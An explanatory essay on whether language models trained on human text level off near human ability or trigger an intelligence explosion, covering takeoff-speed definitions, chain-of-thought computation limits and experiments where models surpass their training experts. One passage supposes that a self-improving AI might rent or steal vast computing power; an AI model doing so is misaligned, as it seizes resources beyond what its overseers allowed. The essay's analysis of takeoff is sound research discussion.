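# Near-human AI from training on human text without an intelligence explosion, and what it would do to the economy

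## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on very large collections of human writing, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. On one view, this method will lead to roughly human-level ability, progress will then continue at a pace people can follow, and the first major consequence will be economic. On the opposing view, models near human level will take over the work of improving AI and soon far surpass human ability.

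The first view bundles together three propositions, and people who argue about it often defend one while their opponents attack another.

- The generality claim: training on human text leads to near-human generality, meaning ability close to that of a competent person across most cognitive work, without far exceeding the best people in all of it.
- The no-explosion claim: AI of that kind does not set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI ever faster, so that ability far beyond human level arrives within months or a few years.
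- The disruption claim: large economic disruption comes anyway.

If the generality claim and the no-explosion claim are both true, AI follows what can be called the gradual path. But someone can accept any one of the generality, no-explosion and disruption claims without the other two. Someone who expects an explosion may fully accept the generality claim, since near-human models would set the explosion off. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, makes the no-explosion claim but doubts generality. It predicts that generative AI will level off until somebody adds abilities such as memory, perhaps by using something other than language models. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, by improving, downgrading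 or eliminating them. That estimate supports the disruption claim and doesn't depend on machines reaching human level.

One can even accept the other two claims and reject disruption. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sketched a world in which engineers can build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician, but it hardly matters because the easy discoveries are gone, a million von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one, and humans remain cheaper to produce.

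### How a language model learns

A language model handles text in units called tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, weighted by how relevant the network computes them to be. For example, the list for "it" can take in information about the noun that the pronoun refers to. Another step then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network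 again.

The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that govern these steps. Pretraining is the first stage of setting them. The network reads a passage from a very large corpus and predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 10%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and zero when it is 100%. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the network has not seen. The network learns grammar and arithmetic without being explicitly taught them, because they improve its predictions. For example, a network that can add will better predict what follows "17 plus 25 is".

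A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. Reinforcement learning changes this. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more probable. The scoring program might run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests, or check the final answer to a sum. Pretraining teaches the model to match text that people wrote, but in reinforcement learning an attempt can score highly even if no person ever wrote anything like it.

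Human text is therefore only part of what today's models learn from. Developers also train them on the output of other models. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* noted this practice when developers mainly used it to build small, cheap models that could match a larger one at a particular task.

"Text training" can mean training a model only to predict human writing, or starting with that and adding other kinds of training. All the current leading models are trained the second way. The same essay argues that human-written material is unlikely to carry models past human ability. Even if that is true of models trained only to predict human writing, it may not be true of models that also receive other training.

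### Where the idea of an explosion comes from

The opposing view is much older than the technology. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave a version of it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay for a book of scientific speculation. He supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance explosively from then on, with human scientists perhaps playing a smaller part and efficient robots causing unemployment. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

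In the same essay, Good also considered something close to the rival view, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then have to be satisfied with machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and other work that needs modest intelligence and an immense memory. These machines would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration, and they would still transform research and trade. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

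The version usually quoted came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In the fuller passage quoted in Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

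Good was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. A bigger problem with using the argument against the gradual path is that it starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, and near-human generality falls well short of that. A machine about as capable as its designers adds to their workforce. Whether that is enough to start a runaway process depends on quantities that Good's argument does not include.

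In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a rise in ability would take weeks or hours instead of years or decades, and would happen inside one AI instead of across the world economy. Yudkowsky and Hanson later collected the debate as a book.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improving AI to compound interest. If an investor holds a bond and spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human brains have stayed roughly constant while technology improved, but an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would become better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky concluded that this process should either peter out or accelerate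 rapidly, because steady improvement at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

He added several ways a jump could happen. A slowly improving AI might rent or steal thousands of times more computing power, or it might become able to do AI theory. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, which he took as a sign that great gains in intelligence need not require vastly more hardware. A common reply is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas engineers will try to make every early AI useful, so early AIs should be far less helpless than a chimpanzee.

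The bond equation does not show what he wanted it to show. A reader pointed out in the comments under the post that *m* can take any value, and that no special value separates fast from slow. For example, money earning 1% a year also compounds, but slowly.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had reframed the question as one about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Neutron output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If they had all arrived promptly, the same factor would have doubled output every tenth of a second. He meant this as a simple example, not as evidence about AI. But it shows that a process can feed on itself and still be slow if each round takes long enough, and the gradual path relies on this.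 In AI research a round includes experiments and training runs, and sometimes new chip factories.

### How fast a slow takeoff is

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. In much of the later debate, "slow" means a takeoff much faster than the one Bostrom called slow.

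That usage goes back to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and thought the second more likely. He argued that before anybody builds a powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

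Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would produce the same growth in four. A rate of 19% is even more unusual compared with the longer record. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts growth at virtually nothing before farming, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and a little over 1% during the Industrial Revolution.

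"Slow" here therefore means that the change comes with warning. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts applied the same test to estimates of past world output, checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC and one based on very sparse records, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

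The warning may not amount to much, either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do anything a human worker can, and AI output triples every year. Setting human output at a constant 100, the sums come out like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
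| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and would fully double with any ordinary growth in human output. That makes this a slow takeoff, even though the figures at the end of year 1 would have looked normal.

### A ceiling, a slow climb and a slow economy

People who say there will be no intelligence explosion may mean one of three things. The first is that, past some level, more training stops producing more ability. The second is that AI will pass human level but take many years to get far beyond it. The third is that the economy will respond slowly, however quickly the models improve, because firms take time to reorganise, laws restrict what machines may do, and much work is physical.

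These call for different evidence. Weak productivity figures might show that firms are slow to adopt AI, but they cannot show that models have stopped improving. A model that beats every expert at mathematics is evidence against a ceiling at human level in mathematics, but little evidence of how soon hospitals will run differently. Christiano's definition makes them easier to confuse because it measures takeoff by world output. If models far surpassed human ability while the economy stood still, his definition would show no takeoff until output grew.

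AI could change the economy substantially even if it improves gradually. 80,000 Hours divides people who have thought hard about the question into two camps. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The "slower" camp, which includes many economists, doubts that AI research can speed itself up in this way, but still expects chips and robots to accelerate growth over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours expects the economy to carry on much as before only if AI's abilities level off or stay confined to a few fields.

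As of December 2026, near-human AI already exists. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have gone from winning medals in school mathematics competitions to proving conjectures that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use AI. At the leading laboratories, it writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, which is the work Good's argument was about.

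## Why text training might level off near human ability

In the 2023 essay *On the future of language models*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expected progress in models trained on human writing to slow somewhere near the best human performance. He argued that such a model gets its abilities by reproducing the kind of thing people write. As it improves, its answers get closer to the ones a good human writer would give, and once they are about that good, this source of improvement runs out. He also thought it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4, three successive OpenAI models, far above human ability. People who expect AI to shoot past human level often reason that nothing is special about that level, so a technology that improves quickly on the way up to it will probably keep improving quickly past it. Cotton-Barratt argued that this reasoning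 does not apply to models trained on human writing.

When a reader objected, Cotton-Barratt restated the claim more modestly. He allowed that scaled-up language models might do some superhuman things. But he said the trend would break near human level, because the models would then need ways to improve other than training on human text, and those would probably work a bit more slowly.

He made a further exception for abilities of the training process itself, such as how well it picks up patterns from data. Human writing doesn't set the level of these abilities, so the usual argument about AI quickly passing human level still applies to them. Knowing the law or giving strategic advice is different, because the model learns those abilities from the text.

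### What a perfect imitator would know

According to Cotton-Barratt, a language model imitates humanity's collective output more than it imitates any one person. To work out how far imitation could go, he distinguished between an actual model, the best model anyone could train on all existing text, and the true distribution of human writing.

The true distribution gives the real odds of every continuation a person might write, and existing text is only a sample from it. Cotton-Barratt admitted that the idea is vague, and suggested imagining everything people would write in many slightly different versions of our world, including versions a little way into the future. To predict the last pages of a long letter, a predictor that gave these odds would need to model the writer's psychology, so it would have to contain models of people at least as rich as the people themselves. It might contain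 more knowledge about the world than humanity has, and could identify which new scientific theories are plausible next steps. But it would probably fail to predict radically new science. A text that begins to describe a radically unfamiliar technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from the future, and an accurate predictor would continue it as one of those.

The best trainable model would know less. Cotton-Barratt imagined a network of less than astronomical size, trained with, say, all the world's computing power for a year. It would be good at predicting people, but it would have no room for very detailed simulations, and it would learn about the world only from text. If people have written about something only a handful of times, or have described it badly, the model could not learn it precisely.

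Actual models fall further short than the best trainable model would, because they train on less text and don't predict even that text as well as they could. Cotton-Barratt called them "inebriated" versions of that model and compared using them to employing a large, cheap workforce of experts who are all a bit drunk.

"Human level" is a loose name for this ceiling, because even the best model trained this way would know far more than any single person. It would draw on every field that people have written about. But training would not reward it for giving a better answer than the text's likely authors would have given. If the model had picked up a fact about biology that no biologist knows, pure prediction would rarely lead it to state that fact. Some critics reply that good enough prediction already requires abilities beyond the authors' own.

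### How much a model can work out per token

Cotton-Barratt's essay also has an argument about computation. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential operations for each token. He compared this with how people do arithmetic. Most of us know from memory that 3 × 7 is 21, but we have to follow a procedure for long division. A single pass through the network has plenty of room for recall and quick rules of thumb, but little for following a procedure.

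Cotton-Barratt's example was a sentence giving the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. In the true distribution of human writing the answer is usually right, because whoever writes such a sentence has generally done the calculation first. A model has to start writing the answer straight away, so he expected even the best trainable model to get it wrong almost every time.

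Division is a slightly weak example. Theorists compare transformers with TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the circuits can grow wider. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), division belongs to this class, so this kind of circuit theory doesn't rule out division in a single run, though it doesn't show that training would find a way to do it either. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he would have been more confident if the example had asked for prime factors. Long arithmetic expressions with many nested operations are a safer example. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can evaluate them at every length in a single run, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

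The limit changes when a model writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought, because each run of the network can then continue from an intermediate result that an earlier run wrote down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth with *T* written steps can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can compute, whereas without those steps its depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence. The chain has to lengthen as the problem grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that chains that grow only with the logarithm of the input's length add little power, while chains that grow in proportion to it add more.

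Writing out steps also reduces how much a model has to memorise. According to the analysis in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), the memory needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits if the model answers directly, but stays roughly constant if it breaks the problem into smaller ones.

The difference is large in practice. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 division problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and counted only exact answers as correct.

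| Model | Correct with little or no reasoning | Tokens used | Correct with full reasoning | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 16.4% | 12 | 54.0% | 9,079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.8% | 100 | 48.0% | 11,462 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.6% | 23 | 47.0% | 8,161 |

The instructions forbade calculators, but the researchers could not check whether the companies' systems used one anyway, so they treated those scores as upper bounds. A shortage of computation does not explain all the low scores in the second column. Models usually read a long number as several tokens, and when Kreitner and colleagues encoded each number as a single token, even a small network learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

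*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler task. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to look up and add. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. R1, the version of that model trained to reason, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

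In the same experiments, models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes when the text in front of them included their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. The weakness looks like a by-product of imitation. Sinha and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Models trained to reason did not have the problem.

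Having a model write out its steps does not give it a procedure it hasn't learned. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), very small networks solved about 85% of new long-division problems with one-digit divisors. But after training on additions of up to three digits, they got all 486 four-digit additions wrong.

Cotton-Barratt had allowed for this way around the limit. He thought that letting a model write long answers would not help much, but that prompting it to show its thinking could help significantly. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The limit on computation per token still holds, but it is no longer a good guide to what a model can work out before it answers, and now mainly affects how much the answer costs. GPT-5 used more than 700 times as many tokens per division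 when it reasoned fully as when it barely reasoned.

### Why each step might need a new corpus

Roger Dearnaley discussed in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) how hard it would be for a model to improve further if it leveled off near human ability. "FOOM" is slang for a very rapid intelligence explosion.

Dearnaley argued that a huge network trained on human text would simulate ordinary people very accurately, but wouldn't simulate a mind far beyond any human's, even if it were big enough to do so in a single run. A network's size limits how capable a mind it can simulate, but doesn't stop it from simulating a less capable one.

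Dearnaley used IQ as a yardstick, though he conceded that the scale may mean little for very high scores. The internet contains nothing written by anyone with an IQ over 200, let alone 1000. It does contain text that no single author could produce quickly, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers that groups have argued over and revised many times. A very large model could learn to write to that standard in one go. He counted that as a superhuman ability, but one that would reach a limit.

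Human text includes a small amount by people with IQs of up to about 160. Dearnaley guessed that a well-tuned model could probably extrapolate from this to imitate someone with an IQ of 180, maybe 200, perhaps 220, or, generously, 240. Extrapolation gets harder because the most important differences are the least predictable. We can easily imagine a cleverer person solving familiar problems faster, or reliably solving those that others solve only occasionally. It is much harder to imagine the solution to a problem that nobody alive has any chance of solving, and harder still to imagine what a whole society of people that clever would learn from one another over generations. Dearnaley compared this to Hollywood films, in which writers of ordinary intelligence give their genius characters a very predictable set of mistakes.

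He saw only one reasonable way to go further. The simulated authors with IQs of 240 would write a new corpus at least as big as the internet, and developers would pretrain a new model on it. That model could extrapolate a bit further and write the next corpus, and so on.

The cost follows from two assumptions. A system *k* times as capable needs a network *k* times as large, so each word it writes costs *k* times as much. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how best to divide a training budget, a network *k* times as large also needs *k* times as much text. The new corpus therefore costs *k* × *k* = *k*² times as much as one the size of the internet written at ordinary human level. The steps work out as follows, with an IQ of 100 as the starting point and a factor of 2.4 for each step until the last:

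| IQ on Dearnaley's scale | *k* | Amount of text | Cost per word | Cost of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 240 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| 576 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 33.2 |
| 1000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The three new corpora together would cost about 139 times as much as the first. AI developers never had to pay for the first, since people had already written it.

A step that needs a lot of computation isn't necessarily slow, because the time it takes is the amount of computation divided by the computing power available. Each step needs *k*² times as much computation as the one before, so if computing power grows by a factor of *k* at every step, each step takes *k*²/*k* = *k* times as long as the last. With *k* = 2.4, if the first step took a year, the next would take 2.4 years and the one after that almost six. Progress would keep a steady pace only if computing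 power grew by a factor of *k*², or 5.76, at every step, and would speed up if computing power grew faster than that.

### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Dearnaley's assumption that the computation needed rises in proportion to IQ is arbitrary. IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure how much computation their thinking takes. A person with an IQ of 160 does not have a brain 1.6 times the usual size. Dearnaley suspected that the computation needed would rise faster than IQ. He also thought that a smarter system of any design would need more knowledge to learn from, which would put the total computation between *k*² and *k*³. A tenfold step would then take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. If engineers instead found ways to make models more capable without increasing the computation needed to run them, *k*² would be too high. The exact exponent matters less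 than whether each step needs more computation than the added computing power can supply.

He also assumed that future models would need as much text for their size as those of 2023. People are a counterexample. *llm catapult*, a set of notes on unexplained features of neural networks, lists as a puzzle that humans appear to learn from multiple orders of magnitude less data. Dearnaley replied that evolution built much into the brain, that people learn from all their senses as well as words, and that each person learns to be one person, while a language model learns to imitate everybody. These points may explain the gap, but they don't show that engineers can't narrow it. If a new method needed only a hundredth of the text, the tenfold step in the table would require no more text than the first corpus. The *k*² rule would still apply to further steps, but the system would already have reached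 the level that Dearnaley used to illustrate an explosion.

The conclusion depends mostly on hardware. Dearnaley conceded that computing power would almost certainly grow by more than a factor of *k* per step at first, because more capable systems would design much better chips, and that this would easily outweigh the *k*² in the computing required. In his account the slowdown comes later, when chips approach physical limits. A given amount of matter can do only so much processing, and signals cannot travel faster than light. From then on, adding computing power means covering more of the planet with chips and power stations. He admitted to "cherry-picking" the growth rate that gave an interesting result.

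This seriously weakens the argument's support for the gradual path. If costs significantly slow progress only when computing is close to its physical limits, they may explain why an intelligence explosion would eventually stop, but they give little reason to expect AI to stay near human level for long.

Some of the new text would have to be scientific papers, and somebody would have to carry out the experiments they describe. Dearnaley left this large amount of work out of his calculation, and including it would strengthen his argument. It seems a better reason to expect slow progress than the *k*² rule, because faster chips don't make cell cultures grow faster.

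### Ways past the ceiling

Dearnaley soon added a postscript with a significant qualification. In some fields, a computer can check answers quickly, reliably and at a reasonable cost. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof, and automated tests can check a small program. He also mentioned physical actions in simulated environments. In such fields, a model can generate its own training data and use a checker to filter out mistakes, so it doesn't need examples written by anyone more capable. Dearnaley thought that this might raise performance far above human levels. He doubted that it would work for enough skills to produce an intelligence explosion, and suggested that there might be extraordinary AI mathematicians long before there were comparable AI scientists. The recent AI proofs of long-open conjectures are consistent with what he thought possible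 in mathematics.

Cotton-Barratt made a similar exception. He wrote that further training on the task itself could take a model past human performance where success has a clear measure, as in choosing winning chess moves. He thought there would not be enough data for this to work in the near future for something as open-ended as building a profitable company.

All leading models now receive reinforcement learning, so Cotton-Barratt's premise that models get their abilities only by emulating people no longer holds. Dearnaley's premise that smarter text must come before a smarter model also fails wherever a program can score the model's attempts. Neither premise was unreasonable for the models of 2023. Both men's doubts about work with slow or unclear feedback, such as running a company or doing laboratory science, are harder to dismiss.

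The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that the knowledge AI could gain from human data was "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* They concluded that AI should learn from its own experience, which they saw as a route to superhuman intelligence. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that hopes to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. It is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. At Google DeepMind, Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats scaling up models and data as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

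Cotton-Barratt also described a way past the ceiling that does not need a checker. People often give better answers after some thought, and it is easy to give a language model more time to think. If a model's quick answers are about as good as a person's, its considered ones could be better. Developers could collect these considered answers and train the next model on them to give answers of that quality straight away. That model would then start its own reflection from a better point. He compared this to how people in the 21st century are, in many respects, meaningfully smarter than people in the 11th.

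This resembles Dearnaley's cycle of new corpora, but Cotton-Barratt estimated its cost. He assumed that GPT-4's training corpus was a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. In mid-2023 GPT-4 cost about $0.10 for 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so generating that much text would have cost roughly $10 billion. Developers might need to replace only a small part of the corpus, which could make an upgrade cheaper by several orders of magnitude, and they would pay less than the retail price. But heavy demand could make computing more expensive, and each sentence would require long reflection, which could raise the cost by a few orders of magnitude. He guessed that each upgraded corpus would cost $100 million to $100 billion.

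The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, and both figures are based on every upgrade costing about the same. Under Dearnaley's rule, the price would rise 5.76 times whenever ability rose 2.4 times. If the first upgrade cost $100 million, the fifth would cost about $110 billion. If the first cost $100 billion, the second would cost $576 billion. Cheaper computing would reduce these figures, so the main difference between the two estimates is whether costs would fall faster than the requirements grew.

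Cotton-Barratt guessed that each upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress, though he was very unsure. He called this "the slow, boring path to superintelligence", but thought that once it was working well it could deliver centuries' worth of progress in how to think within a year.

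## How a text-trained model can surpass the people who wrote the text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting exactly what people wrote, which is often much harder than writing as well as they do. So a model that already writes as well as a good human author can still have much to gain from human writing, though Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes otherwise.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

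Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model predicting a text may need abilities that the text's author did not need. His example was a list on the internet in which each line shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write a line, someone picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to work out which primes produced it. As the primes get longer, multiplying them stays easy, but finding them from their product becomes extremely hard. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to be able to do this with large primes.

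Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A model that could predict a scientific paper's results section from its methods section would be predicting something the researchers didn't know until they ran the experiment. An author may spend days revising a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Knowing both the right answer and a particular pupil's usual mistakes helps in predicting that the pupil will write 7 × 8 = 54. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who can play a character who makes mistakes without being equally prone to them herself.

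*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post from the same period, gives the example of games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. If people post many of these games online, a model that played at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better than one that played like a human, even if a human typed them in. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the point more generally by comparing a training corpus to a camera pointed at the world. What people write depends on what is happening around them, so a good predictor has to model an author's surroundings as well as the author, though probably in less detail the further they are from the author.

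A model may never learn everything that training would reward. One critic imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program trained on it will probably win only a third of the time. A language model of limited size will likewise learn whatever reduces its loss most with the least capacity. Since the internet has far more ordinary prose than lists of prime factors, that favors learning to predict prose over learning to factor numbers.

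Readers also objected to Yudkowsky's stronger statement that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. People also try to predict things that are as hard to predict as anything in a text corpus, such as the results of a particle collider. In the discussion, he endorsed a narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This is enough to refute the idea that human text can't reward superhuman ability, but it doesn't show that any real model achieves it.

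### Knowing an answer and giving it

A model that only predicts text will rarely give a better answer than the text's likely authors would, even if it has learned one. If most forum replies to a medical question are wrong, the best prediction of the next reply is a wrong answer. The same model might produce excellent chess moves after a heading that names two Stockfish engines and blunders after one that names two beginners.

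The model's output therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as picking out the possible worlds in which a given text exists and seeing what comes next there. But the text is only evidence about what those worlds are like. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* thought a future model could conceivably produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, if the prompt presented the proof as one that people had verified extensively. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about radically new science, a good predictor would more likely continue such a prompt as if it were fiction or a mistake.

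It is also unclear how much of a model's useful thinking happens in the computation that produces its predictions, rather than in the text it predicts. A model asked how a news story will turn out could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person reasoning about the story step by step would write. If the second method works better, the model is relying on steps it has copied from people, and the quality of those steps limits it more than the actress comparison implies. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against settling this question by defining a model as a next-token predictor. People's brains also predict what they will sense next, and this does not tell us much about how people think.

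### Averaging out mistakes

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model's average score will exceed that of the best expert who contributed to its training data.

The result depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how a program uses the model's probabilities to pick an answer. At temperature *τ*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales them to add up to 1. At *τ* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As *τ* approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely answer.

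At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator cannot beat the best expert. If *k* experts are equally likely to answer any question, the model learns the average of their answers:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

Here *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. The model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

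A lower temperature changes this. Imagine a question with five possible answers, and many experts who make independent mistakes. Each has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer and a 10% chance of choosing each wrong one, so the model learns those odds. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each of the four wrong ones. After rescaling, the model is right 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the time. But now imagine that the experts share a misconception, so that 40% give the right answer and 60% all give the same wrong one. The same procedure makes the model worse:

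| Temperature | Correct when mistakes are independent | Correct when most experts share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would beat that expert. A model trained on just one expert can do this if the expert knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. So can a model trained on specialists who are right in their own fields and guess elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one field.

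The researchers tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion available, and limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models received only the moves and results as text, not the board or the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger groups' moves did vary less, so averaging had less variation to remove.

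Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. When the 1000-capped model played Stockfish's weakest level, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the pattern of weak players, who usually play reasonably until they make one terrible move.

Averaging let the model surpass the individual players it learned from, but only up to about the level those players would reach if they stopped blundering. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

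### Combining what different people know

A shared misconception does less damage if the people who hold it mostly write about other things. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that learns to imitate the likely writer of a legal answer will tend to sound like a lawyer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. It calls the averaging of mistakes skill denoising, and adds skill generalization, in which a model combines pieces of knowledge that no single author had all of.

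They tested all three on a network of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each had some true and some false beliefs, had them write paragraphs about the network, and trained language models on those paragraphs. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, but the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was almost perfect.

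Generalization, which meant combining facts that no single author had connected, was harder. For example, one author might know which country a composer was born in, while another knows that country's capital. The researchers trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On questions that needed facts from two different experts, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which words appear together. Rewording the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step, because it could then look up each fact separately.

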